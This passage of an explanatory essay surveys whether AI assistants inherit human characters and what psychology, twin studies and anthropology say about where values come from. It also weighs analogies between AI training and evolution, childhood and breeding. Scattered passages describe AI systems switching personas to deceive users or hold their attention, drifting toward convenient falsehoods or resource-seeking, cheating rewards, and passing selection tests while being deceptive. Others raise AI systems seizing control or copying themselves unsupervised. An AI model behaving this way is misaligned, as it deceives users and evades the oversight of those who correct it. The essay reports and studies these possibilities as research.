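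These results support the claim that assistants inherit traits from human characters, but they suggest that the idea of selecting one coherent person is too simple. They also complicate the plan to write better role models. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about humans, so a story about a likeable human adviser with a bad habit could do as much damage as one about a villainous robot. Real training data would dilute such stories, and the effect was much weaker in some of the diluted mixtures tested.

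### Whether anything besides the character has aims

If every aim in the system belongs to the Assistant, then making the system safe only requires giving that character good intentions. Marks and colleagues call the most reassuring version of this idea the operating system view, in which the network runs a simulation that contains the Assistant and has no more purpose of its own than the laws of physics have. At the other extreme is the view that the network is a "shoggoth", an alien monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.

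Marks and colleagues also describe a possibility in between. If developers reward a system for keeping users engaged, it could learn to switch characters until the user seems interested. The system as a whole would then pursue the user's attention even though none of its characters wants it. Deception could arise in the same way. For example, a model might be able to play Alice, who knows about recent events, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training rewards the model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up, which would mislead the user without Bob lying. One reader suggested training a detector on ordinary lies and checking whether it detects this kind of switch.

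Marks and colleagues looked for aims the model might have outside the character it plays. They wrote a message in which the user promises to flip a coin, then give the model a probability problem if it lands heads or ask for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. They stopped the message just before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model was close to even.

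The Assistant was not the one writing this line, so its preferences had influenced text outside its own lines. Supporters of the shoggoth view can say that the network itself has acquired those preferences. Supporters of the operating system view can say that the character's traits have spread into other text. Another possible explanation is that the network has learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues don't think the test shows which explanation is right.

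However, there is little sign of an alien agent behind the character. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued with what looked like the end of a data file, much as a base model would. An alien agent would presumably pursue its own plans outside chats too, unless it was hiding. Switching between characters is more worrying because it doesn't require a hidden agent, only a reward that the model can earn by playing some sequence of characters.

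### Whether heavy reinforcement learning wears the character away

Reinforcement learning can produce capable agents without any human characters to draw on. It has trained networks that started from random numbers to superhuman strength at chess and Go. The more of this training a language model gets after pretraining, the more chance it has to acquire aims that don't come from any character. Marks and colleagues write that developers scaled up post-training substantially during 2025 and that the theory did not seem to become less useful, but they find it plausible that it will become less useful in future.

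One reader expected reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant gradually instead of replacing it. The character might come to understand "honest" in a way that permits convenient falsehoods. It might also start gathering resources to be helpful and end up gathering them for their own sake. One of the essay's authors compared this to the evolution of forelimbs, suggesting that the resulting character would descend from the original Assistant but no longer resemble anyone in the text.

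Several findings from 2026 suggest that reinforcement learning somewhat weakens the human characters that models learn from text. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that this training does more than choose between characters, because under enough pressure a model's written reasoning becomes harder for people to read. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) finds that models trained with automatically checkable rewards, such as for correct answers, are less faithful when told to play a character, but the models it compares come from different companies and differ in other ways too.

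*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports experiments on models first trained to have a character that included a liking for cheese and a preference for America. After further reinforcement learning on harmless requests, with no reward for changing either taste, the models still preferred cheese 90% to 99.7% of the time, but their preference for America ended between 19% and 89%. After ordinary training on coding tasks, the preference for America was 60% in a model whose character came from rules assigned to it and 77% in one whose rules were grounded in values. So a trait can fade without anyone training against it, and it is hard to predict which traits will.

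In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a model choose its own rewards for answers to questions that were mostly about itself. The 60 runs began with the same model and used the same questions in the same order, but no two ended alike. One version said it loved the universe, another called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and some claimed to have feelings. Most were fairly consistent across different questions, which suggests that reinforcement learning can give a system a character, though it is very hard to predict which one. The model was tiny, and no developer would train one this way.

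Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning and grew. But their training tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, and they do not believe the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. Højmark and colleagues measured growing deference to the grader in o3, but during a run with no safety training. Neither result shows what happens when a model with a well-written character trains for a very long time on tasks that reward success by any means.

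Even if the character survives, it may not suit a far more capable system. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* compares a language model to a market of traders who bet on the next word. Pretraining bankrupts the traders who predict badly, and post-training mostly moves money among those who are still rich. Post-training can therefore favour a helpful character only if that character still has money after pretraining. Pretraining data contains no true accounts of a superintelligence, so a helpful superintelligent character would have to come from fiction or from documents that developers write.

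## What is known about where human values come from

Each of the four arguments depends on an account of how people come to care about things, whether through evolution, childhood rewards, inborn social drives or culture. Psychologists and anthropologists have directly studied how genes, upbringing and culture influence values, though rarely all three at once.

### Gut reactions and the reasons people give

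For much of the 20th century, psychologists who studied morality assumed that people reach moral judgements by conscious reasoning and get better at it as they grow up. In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually have a quick feeling that something is right or wrong, and then look for reasons to support it. According to *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010), one of the main reasons for this view was that people often cannot explain their strongest moral convictions.

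Haidt's best-known evidence came from an unpublished experiment with 31 students at the University of Virginia. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* reports that the students judged three stories and considered two requests. One story was the Heinz dilemma, about whether a man may steal to save the life of someone he loves, and the researchers expected students to reason about it calmly. The other two stories involved incest and cannibalism, and the requests were to drink juice that had had a sterilised cockroach dipped in it and to sign away one's soul after death. The researchers expected these four to provoke strong reactions that the students could not justify.

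In the incest story, an adult brother and sister sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When students objected, an interviewer pointed out the details that seemed to answer their objections. The share who said the act was all right rose only from 20% to 32%. Many of the others finally said they couldn't explain why the act was wrong but just knew it was, a state Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

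Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had reasons that the interview had discouraged them from giving. The researchers first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the pair would keep the secret (83), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that no one would suffer bad consequences (20).

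Next they interviewed 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of the act. None of the 19 who heard the interviewer's counterarguments changed their minds. The students gave about two reasons each on average at first, but only 0.3 after the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred. Most agreed that they had no strong reason but felt that the act was wrong. Yet all 21 still doubted that it would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said that they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if the act were harmless.

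In a third study, 53 students answered questions weeks apart about whether the act was wrong, whether they believed it was harmless, and whether breaking a moral norm can be wrong when nobody gets hurt. Only 14 believed the act was harmless and also thought harmless violations are acceptable, so only they had no reason to object. Four of the 14 had objected anyway, and after interviews only one kept an objection he could not defend.

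Royzman and colleagues put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, which understates how common it was because 39 of the students could not have counted as dumbfounded. Among those who could, the rate was 1 in 14, still far below the 68% implied by Haidt's figures. The students' doubts that the act was harmless may have come from their disapproval, since someone who feels that an act is wrong may conclude that it must hurt somebody. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that a person who sincerely expects harm does have a reason. That defeats the claim that people have no reasons, but it doesn't show that the reasons came before the feeling.

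*Just wrong?* reports dumbfounded answers to a standard set of stories in a Chinese sample of 165 people, an Indian sample of 181 and a mixed sample of 264, mainly from North Africa and the Middle East. The effect therefore does not seem limited to American students, although researchers still disagree about how common it is. The paper also cites earlier experiments as evidence that beliefs about harm cannot adequately explain such answers.

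People may have learned even these stubborn reactions. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* points out that people rarely discuss taboo acts. When such an act comes up, someone calls it wrong, perhaps looks disgusted, and changes the subject. A child who hears many such exchanges learns firmly that the act is wrong but hardly ever hears why. So we can't infer from the speed of a moral reaction whether it is inborn.

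### Valuing an action and valuing its outcome

In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed an explanation of why some moral reactions hardly respond to argument, using research on how animals learn from reward. An animal can value an action because it has turned out well before, or it can work out what the action would bring about now and value that outcome. Researchers can tell the two apart by making the outcome less appealing, for example by training rats to press a lever for food and then pairing the food with illness. Rats with a little training then press less, but rats with a great deal of training tend to keep pressing, even though they no longer want the food.

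Suppose a boy hits his brother three times and gets a scolding each time, scored as −1. If the value he attaches to hitting starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the latest result each time, it goes to −0.5, then −0.75, then −0.875. He then plays a game where he has to hit a realistic dummy. If he considers only the outcome, the value of hitting is about 0, because nobody will be hurt or angry. But the value he learned for the action is still −0.875, so he may feel reluctant anyway.

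Cushman and colleagues had found this kind of reluctance in adults in 2012. They asked people to perform harmless acts that looked violent, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter's face. The participants knew nobody would be hurt, but their blood vessels narrowed, which is a sign of stress. The narrowing was greater than in people who only watched or who made similar movements that did not look violent.

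This may also explain why, in thought experiments, many people would flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save five, but would not push someone in front of it to save five. Pushing resembles acts that have got people into trouble all their lives. When researchers repeated such experiments in 45 countries, they found that physical force affected people's judgements in every group of cultures. That result fits an inborn aversion to violence, but it also fits a learned one, since children nearly everywhere presumably get told off for pushing.

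Cushman's distinction matters to both shard theory and its critics. Most of the learned influences that Pope and Turner describe begin as something like habits, but a person can criticise a habit by thinking about its results. Experiments on habits and outcomes don't show how often people revise their values in this way, or in what direction.

### What infants prefer

Young babies have had little time to learn from other people, so psychologists have looked to them for signs of inborn values. The most famous such study is *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007). Babies watched a puppet try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below and another pushed it back down. When offered both characters, 12 of 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Babies also preferred a helper to a neutral character and a neutral character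 to a hinderer. The researchers took this as support for the view that judging others by how they treat third parties is a biological adaptation.

Other psychologists noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top, and suggested that babies simply like whichever character appears alongside bouncing. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) replies that babies' preference depends on whether the climber looks toward its goal, which suggests they understand what the climber is trying to do.

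The hill scene result has replicated poorly. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, followed detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper, as expected by chance. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* describes a much larger attempt, in which 37 laboratories on five continents tested babies between five and a half and ten and a half months old. The analysis included 567 babies. Among those who saw characters help or hinder a climber, about 49% chose the helper. Among those who saw characters push a lifeless object up or down the hill, about 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The preference may be weaker than the 2007 study suggested, may appear later in childhood, or may not exist.

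Hamlin and other researchers think the wider evidence still supports a preference for helpers. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, tested 141 babies over video calls with a different scene, in which a puppet drops its ball and other characters either return it or take it away. The babies looked longer at characters that always helped than at characters that always hindered. When one of a character's five acts didn't match the other four, the results were mixed if that act came last, and the preference disappeared if it came first. If these babies were judging character, they could do so only in very simple cases. Woo and colleagues also cite analyses that pool many studies and find an overall preference for helpers. But pooled results depend on which studies researchers choose to run and publish, so the large coordinated study is better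 evidence about the hill scene.

Geraci, Surian and colleagues tested five-day-old babies in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (2025). The babies saw two looping animations side by side, each showing two grey balls. In one experiment, one ball approached the other in the first animation and avoided it in the second. In another experiment, one ball pushed the other up a slope in one animation and down a slope in the other. The babies watched the friendlier animation for about 45 seconds on average, against 25 to 30 seconds for the unfriendlier one, and in each experiment 14 of 18 looked longer at the friendlier one. Other babies showed no clear overall preference when one of the balls was lifeless.

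In a repeat of the helping experiment, 14 of 18 babies again looked longer at helping. The researchers also planned to repeat the version with a lifeless ball, but the first author changed universities and lost access to newborns. The samples are small, and it would be odd for five-day-olds to have a strong preference that hundreds of older babies don't show in a similar scene. However, one study measured looking and the other measured reaching.

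Even a solid result from the infant studies would show only what babies attend to. A baby can look at a helper without wanting to help, so the studies are better evidence about what people can tell apart from birth than about what motivates them.

### How twin studies measure heritability

Researchers can estimate how much genes explain the differences between people's values by comparing identical and fraternal twins. Identical twins have nearly the same genes, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Both usually grow up in the same home, so if identical twins have more similar attitudes than fraternal twins do, genes are a likely reason.

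Suppose that researchers measure how much people value tradition. The correlation between twins' scores, which is 1 if the scores match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, is 0.60 for identical twins and 0.40 for fraternal twins. The simplest model attributes the resemblance to genes (A) and to the shared home (C):

identical twins: A + C = 0.60

fraternal twins: A/2 + C = 0.40

Subtracting the second line from the first gives A/2 = 0.20, so A is 0.40 and C is 0.20. The remaining 0.40 covers whatever makes identical twins differ, such as different friends, chance events and errors in the questionnaire. Heritability is A, or 40% in this example, which is about what researchers report for political values and the main personality traits.

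The calculation assumes that being treated more alike does not make identical twins more similar than fraternal twins. In studies of twins whose parents were wrong about whether they were identical or fraternal, the mistake seems to matter little for most traits. The calculation also assumes that people don't choose partners who resemble them in the trait being studied. But people often marry someone with similar politics, which makes fraternal twins more genetically alike than the calculation assumes. It then underestimates the influence of genes and overestimates that of the home.

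A heritability of 40% for love of tradition means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in that trait among people in one population at one time, not that genes supply 40% of any one person's love of tradition. Suppose genetic differences contribute 4 units of variation and everything else contributes 6, so that heritability is 4/10. If schools and homes became more alike and the 6 fell to 3, heritability would rise to 4/7, or about 57%, without any change in people's genes.

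We can also learn almost nothing from heritability about the origins of traits that everyone shares. Genes are the reason people grow two legs, but most differences in the number of legs come from accidents and surgery, so the heritability of leg number is close to zero. Similarly, a twin study would not detect a social drive that was equally strong in everyone.

A heritability estimate also doesn't show how genes have their effect. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that refuses to send red-haired children to school. Genes for red hair would then make people less likely to read, and reading would be partly heritable, even though those genes don't affect the parts of the brain used for reading.

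### Miller's case against shard theory

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that twin studies contradict shard theory, which he saw as a version of the old idea that the mind starts as a blank slate, with a few inborn rewards added. A 2015 analysis of 2,748 papers, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 49%. Miller listed religious commitment, attitudes to dishonesty, sensitivity to injustice, vegetarianism and fussiness about food among the partly heritable traits. For most traits, growing up in the same family made little lasting difference.

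Miller also argued that if genes set up a few rewards before birth and experience shaped everything else, heritability should fall with age. It often rises instead. The heritability of general intelligence increases from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and one study found that the heritability of helpful behaviour rose between ages two and seven. Brain imaging has also found that genes influence the wiring of the whole cortex, which shard theory describes as mostly starting out random.

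Alex Turner had already answered a similar objection by pointing to mathematics. Mathematical skill is partly heritable, yet early humans had little use for most mathematics, and Turner doubts that genes encode any. Genes might instead affect how well certain brain regions learn, or how their cells are first connected. They could influence values in the same way. A child whose genes make other people's smiles twice as pleasant could learn different values than another child with the same upbringing, without having any gene for friendship.

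It seems that values can be heritable without being written in the genes. Their heritability rises with age, but this is not decisive evidence that genes specify them, because older children increasingly choose their own surroundings. A slightly more sociable child seeks out company, gets more practice at friendship and becomes more sociable still, so learning increases heritability.

But the reply makes shard theory less complete. If inborn settings account for much of the difference between people, the theory can't explain anyone's values until somebody specifies the settings. A reader sympathetic to shard theory accepted this in the discussion of Miller's essay. Miller asked why some people become addicted to fentanyl and others don't, and why some stay childless for a career while others settle down young and have six children. Shard theory is consistent with all of these outcomes but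 did not predict who would have which.

The small effect of the shared home is a problem for the view that parents instil values mainly through rewards and punishments. It is less of a problem for the view that values come from experience of all kinds, since friends, teachers and accidents can differ between siblings. Families do pass on some values, though. Twin researchers have found that genes influence how religious people are, but that which religion they belong to depends mainly on culture.

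### When ordinary care is missing

Twin studies mostly compare children from ordinary homes, so they provide little evidence about the effects of growing up without a family home. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, led by Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah, studied children in Romanian institutions, where a few staff looked after many infants and rarely talked or played with them. Starting in the early 2000s, the researchers randomly assigned 136 children, aged about six months to two and a half years, to either new foster families or the usual care. They compared both groups with 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

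At three and a half years old, children who received the usual care scored an average of 77 on a test of mental development, compared with 86 for children in foster care and 103 for children who had never been in an institution. About 18% of the children in usual care had a secure attachment to a caregiver, compared with 49% of the fostered children and 65% of those who had never been in an institution. Children who moved to a foster family before age two generally did better than those who moved later.

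The researchers also found that, at about age 12, children who had lived in institutions showed more callousness than those who had not. Among boys, but not girls, those assigned to foster care showed less than those assigned to the usual care, and the difference seemed to depend on whether the caregiver responded when the child was upset.

Because the researchers assigned the children at random, genes cannot easily explain the difference between the two groups. This makes the project much stronger evidence for the effects of upbringing than a comparison of kind and unkind families, in which parents pass on genes as well as habits. The result for boys comes from a small group, though, and severe neglect harms language, attention and growth as well as social feeling. The project shows that inborn drives need some ordinary care to develop normally, but not that particular lessons or rewards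 produce particular values.

### How much societies differ

Nearly all the twin and infant studies took place in a few rich countries. More than 90% of the participants in psychology experiments still come from the United States, Canada and a few countries in Western Europe. If people in these places share most of their culture, studies of them will miss most of culture's influence.

In 2001 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported experiments in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries, including foragers, herders and farmers. In one experiment, the ultimatum game, a player receives a sum worth at least a day's local wages and offers part of it to an anonymous second player. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept any amount, so a selfish first player would offer very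 little. University students usually offer 40% to 50%, and often reject offers below 20%.

Average offers in the 15 societies ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58% among the Lamalera of Indonesia, who hunt whales in large crews and divide the catch by detailed rules. The most common Machiguenga offer was 15%, and the second players nearly always accepted, apparently because they saw no reason why a stranger should share. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players rejected offers of more than half. Accepting an unrequested gift there creates a debt, which the giver may call in at an awkward moment.

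In Kenya, a group of Orma herders played a different game, in which each person could contribute to a common pot. They recognised it as *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for a village project such as a school, and contributed generously. Offers across the 15 societies tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and where making a living depended more on cooperation outside the family. Individual differences such as age, sex or wealth explained little of the variation in offers.

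Henrich and colleagues could not show that markets or cooperation caused the generosity, and they studied too few societies for the statistics to do more than suggest an explanation. People may also have been responding to what the game resembled in their daily lives, rather than acting on a general value of fairness. But the groups differed far too much for a single inborn sense of fair shares to explain their behaviour, and no group behaved as if its members cared only about money.

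Judgements of right and wrong also vary. Haidt and colleagues told people in Brazil and Philadelphia about a woman who cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. Well-off Philadelphians mostly saw no moral wrong because nobody was hurt, while poorer people, especially in Brazil, condemned it. Royzman and colleagues told the same story to 26 students at the University of Pennsylvania, and only 27% called it wrong. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* describes a larger comparison in which purity was the moral value most strongly related to culture. People in less Westernised societies endorsed it more.

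### What nobody has measured

Few researchers would now argue that human values come from genes alone or upbringing alone. Genes alone cannot explain why the Machiguenga and the Lamalera divide money so differently, or why foster care made some boys less callous. Identical twins also have more similar values than fraternal twins who grew up in the same home, which upbringing alone cannot explain.

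Researchers disagree about what genes contribute to human values. They have no agreed list of inborn human drives and no figures for how strong each one is. People with Williams syndrome, who lack about 26 genes on one copy of chromosome 7, are often unusually friendly to strangers from early childhood. This suggests that genes can change how rewarding a person finds other people, but the missing genes also affect much else, and nobody has worked out how their absence leads to the friendliness. Byrnes's proposed circuits are one attempt to fill this gap.

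It is even harder to learn how drives and experience combine. Researchers cannot raise children without a particular drive, or give one child more reward for a smile than another and watch for 20 years. They have to infer the process from adults in whom it has finished or infants who have barely begun it. Many years of learning separate a baby looking at a helpful puppet from an adult keeping a promise to a friend who will never know, and no study has followed those years closely enough to show which experiences mattered.

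## Why it is hard to predict AI goals from evolution and childhood

Even if we fully understood where human values come from, it would still be unclear which process AI training most resembles. The usual candidates are evolution and the learning a brain does within a lifetime. Some writers prefer to compare AI training to selective breeding, in which people choose which animals reproduce.

| | Evolution | Lifetime learning | Selective breeding | Training a language model |
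|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genome, which then builds a brain | The connections in one brain | The genome, which then builds a brain | Every parameter of one network |
| How often feedback comes | Once a generation | Within seconds, throughout life | Once a generation | After every batch of examples |
| Does the learner already have the concept being trained? | No: no early human had a concept of genetic fitness | Often: a child can recognise dogs before growing fond of them | Rarely: no puppy starts life knowing what owners want | Often, once pretraining is over |
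| Who chooses the environment? | Nobody | Parents and society, and increasingly the learner | The breeder | The developers |
| Does anyone inspect and correct? | No | Parents and teachers do, but they cannot change inborn rewards | The breeder does, by choosing which animals reproduce | The developers do, mostly by testing behaviour |

Training a language model has most in common with lifetime learning in the first three rows and with selective breeding in the last two.

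### Pope's case against evolution

Evolution is the traditional comparison, and teachers still use it. For example, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses it to explain how a network's own objective can differ from its training objective.

Quintin Pope thinks we can learn almost nothing about AI from this comparison, partly because animals are shaped on two levels. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls evolution the outer loop and an animal's learning during its life the inner loop. Evolution can change what an animal comes to want only through the inner loop's rewards and learning rules, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the network that does the thinking.

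The two loops also update at very different rates. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, supposes that a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, so each brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every small genetic change in the species. For most of the history of life, everything an animal had learned was lost when it died. Human culture preserved some of it, and Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

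The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities could suddenly outgrow whatever had kept its goals in check, as human abilities outgrew evolution's control. Pope replies that to repeat the human case, developers would have to build a learner whose own objective didn't include human values, give it billions of times more learning than the outer process that produced it, and leave it unsupervised. He doubts anyone would do this, partly because it would be a very inefficient way to make a capable system.

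He concludes from this that, in general, if we know what caused something in evolution, and that cause is absent from AI development, then evolution's example is no evidence about AI. He imagines a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers learn nothing from those explosions about how likely their own cars are to explode.

Pope's rule seems right, but it requires us to know the cause. In the online discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, one contributor agreed that enough detail about deep learning would make the comparison unnecessary, but doubted that researchers have enough yet. The rule is most convincing for the sudden growth in human abilities, because culture explains it well. It is less convincing for values, because nobody has a comparable explanation of how people acquire them.

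### Whether the learner already has the concept

Pope argues that humans don't care about genetic fitness because selection can only favour traits that vary. If 60 people in a group of 100 dote on their children and 40 don't, later generations can become more doting. If none of the 100 knows what a gene is, nobody can value spreading genes more than anyone else does, so selection cannot favour that value. Alex Turner made the same point about lifetime learning, arguing that reward could not strengthen thoughts about genetic fitness in early humans because none of them had such thoughts.

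Hubinger and colleagues had made a related point in 2019. Early humans could see food and feel pain, so genes could fairly easily attach rewards to these. But early humans could not have learned about DNA from anything they saw or felt. To want to spread it, they would have had to be born with a model of DNA and of everything that affects fitness, and encoding that model would have taken far more genetic information.

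A language model, by contrast, can usually explain genetic fitness, honesty and human welfare before post-training begins. If humans failed to value genetic fitness because they lacked the concept, that is weak evidence about whether a model will learn to value what its developers want when it already has the concept.

However, understanding a concept does not make a system care about it. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody has to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. Pope's argument removes one reason to expect failure, but it does not show that training will make the system care about the right concept.

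Pope answers the example of ice cream similarly in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Ice cream did not exist in the ancestral environment, so evolution could not penalise a taste for it, whereas developers can penalise behaviour they dislike. Developers do have this advantage, but only for behaviour that comes up during training or testing. If the AI's equivalent of ice cream is something that nobody has invented yet, developers are in much the same position as evolution was.

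### The case for lifetime learning

Pope prefers to compare AI training with a person's learning rather than with evolution, because training and learning both directly change a system with a very large number of adjustable parts. The comparison with learning also offers more evidence, since the human species evolved once, while billions of people have grown up with somewhat different brains, rewards and surroundings. Researchers can watch children learn today, but they can only guess at what early humans faced.

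Pope thinks these billions of lives show a fairly predictable link between what people found rewarding and what they came to value. Someone who grew up playing happily with dogs usually wants dogs to exist and be well, and Pope doesn't expect such a person to get rid of dogs if given enormous power. Like Turner, he doesn't claim that people pursue reward itself.

Byrnes makes a similar comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, where AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI about as versatile as a person. He compares the genome to the program code, lifetime learning to training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained system. Engineers take the place of evolution because they write the code. Byrnes notes that people have invented learning algorithms by ordinary engineering, just as the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds instead of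 running generations of random aircraft designs against each other. He had no idea whether this would make it easier or harder to build a safe system.

In predicting how an AI's goals will relate to its training, Pope gave about 60% of the weight to human learning, about 4% to evolution, and the remaining 36% to a mixture that included economics, politics, microbial ecology and current results in machine learning. He said he had not considered these figures very deeply. He later added that he had moved quite a lot of weight towards results in machine learning, so even the best-known advocate of the childhood comparison has come to rely more on direct study of AI systems.

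### Objections to the childhood comparison

Nearly everyone inherits similar drives, so billions of human lives resemble billions of training runs with almost the same code and the same reward function. They provide plenty of evidence about what happens when the upbringing changes, but very little about the effect of changing the rewards.

A commenter raised a version of this problem with Pope, arguing that human reward circuits are mostly the same from person to person, while developers have to search for an AI's reward function, which is more like what evolution did. Pope replied that people blind from birth lack all the rewards that depend on sight and still end up with ordinary human values, so values can't be very sensitive to the exact rewards. But blind children still enjoy voices, touch and company, so their case tests only a modest change in rewards. The sociopaths Byrnes describes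 may be better evidence about larger changes, although it's unclear exactly how their drives differ.

Nobody has a learning rule for the brain equivalent to the one written in the code for gradient descent, either. The discussion that questioned Pope's level of detail also includes the observation that brains may not use gradients at all, whereas evolution more or less does. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues that under a few assumptions the expected change in any trait under selection follows the gradient of fitness. On this view, gradient descent is a much faster way to calculate the kind of step natural selection takes.

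Defenders of the evolution comparison have another answer, which a pessimist called Doomimir gives in the fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy*. Evolution is the only known case in which a blind outer process produced a generally intelligent learner. A child starts with a brain that evolution built, whereas a neural network starts with near-random numbers. Byrnes's point that engineers write the learning algorithm only partly answers this, because nobody designs the methods of reasoning that a network develops during training.

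If evolution produced general intelligence, other blind processes might do so too, and the resulting intelligence might not want what the process selected for. But evolution is the only example we have and may not be typical, so we can't infer from it how likely these outcomes are.

### Selective breeding

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano compares AI training to selectively breeding humans. He thinks natural selection is a fairly weak analogy because people can deliberately shape an AI's training. If people bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), he expects the results would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might plausibly break down only at a level very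 far beyond current human abilities.

This forecast is tentative and only partly reassuring. Christiano also thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and permanently take control from humanity. But unlike Yudkowsky and Soares's account, his forecast includes a long period in which selection works and people can study the problem. It also assumes that systems improve gradually, so that selection keeps up with their abilities.

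Dogs are an encouraging example, because people bred many of them for obedience and low aggression. Simplicia, the optimist in *The Standard Analogy*, expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and loyalty would stay roughly loyal even as they became smarter than humans. Doomimir replies with two selective breeding programmes that went wrong. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of breeding less. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got hens that bullied their neighbours into laying less.

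Simplicia answers that someone who had thought carefully about the selection pressure might have predicted both results. She also points out that breeders can work only with traits the animals already have and can give only very sparse feedback. Nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English, but developers can give a network billions of examples of exactly the output they want.

A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares's book used tigers to argue against the breeding comparison. Deer and antelope have trouble telling orange from green, so selection for hiding from them produced an orange animal that humans easily notice. Similarly, developers may get what they test for along with something conspicuous that none of their tests can detect. Dog breeders can rely on centuries of experience with dogs, whereas AI developers start with a system that nobody understands well.

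Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study mathematically what happens when the standard of selection is wrong. In their model, one action succeeds with probability p in each generation and a second action succeeds otherwise. A family line grows fastest if a fraction p of its members choose the first action. If the fraction is f instead, the expected loss of growth per generation, measured in logarithms, is:

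loss = p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose p is 0.7, but whoever judges the members wrongly believes that 0.5 is best. A line that starts at 0.2 loses 0.58 at first. As it improves by the judge's standard, it approaches 0.5, where it stays and loses 0.08. A line that starts at 0.7 loses nothing at first, then gets worse as its measured score improves. Lo and Zhao prove that if individuals generate more variants of themselves and keep the best by the wrong standard, they only reach the wrong behaviour sooner. In the model, natural selection acting on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly.

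*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar result by treating alignment tests as selection on a population of models. Most of the simulated strategies ended with deceptive models that scored highly but had low true value. The only strategy that improved performance, reduced deceptive beliefs and increased true value combined better evaluators with tests that changed over time. The simulation can't be used to estimate how often real models acquire deceptive beliefs, but it shows that selecting models by test scores can fail even when everyone is trying to select for good behaviour.

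People may also lose control of the selection. Biologists commonly call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich apply this idea to AI in *The Selfish Machine*. GPT-5 exists because people decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild. Boudry and Friederich therefore reject the argument that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. But they warn that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people have bred fighting dogs and armies may want lethal machines. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, they could go feral, and blind selection might then favour the selfish traits that people fear. Lo and Zhao consider the possibility that AI systems increasingly direct their own improvement, in which case humans would no longer be the breeders even if no system had gone feral.

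### One fact, opposite forecasts

Most people care about their children. Nobody in this debate denies it, but writers draw opposite lessons from it.

Suppose we compare evolution to training, and genetic fitness to the goal developers intend. In *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, Yudkowsky writes that parental love bears "the specific design signature of natural selection" in the conditions of hunter-gatherer life. Love for children spread because it helped to spread genes. Doomimir adds that this link is much weaker in industrial societies, where parents can help their children in many ways that do nothing for their genes. If the analogy holds, an AI will acquire something close to the intended goal, then drift away from it as its options increase.

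Sotala treats care for offspring as evolution's target, so the same comparison suggests that training an AI to care about people might work.

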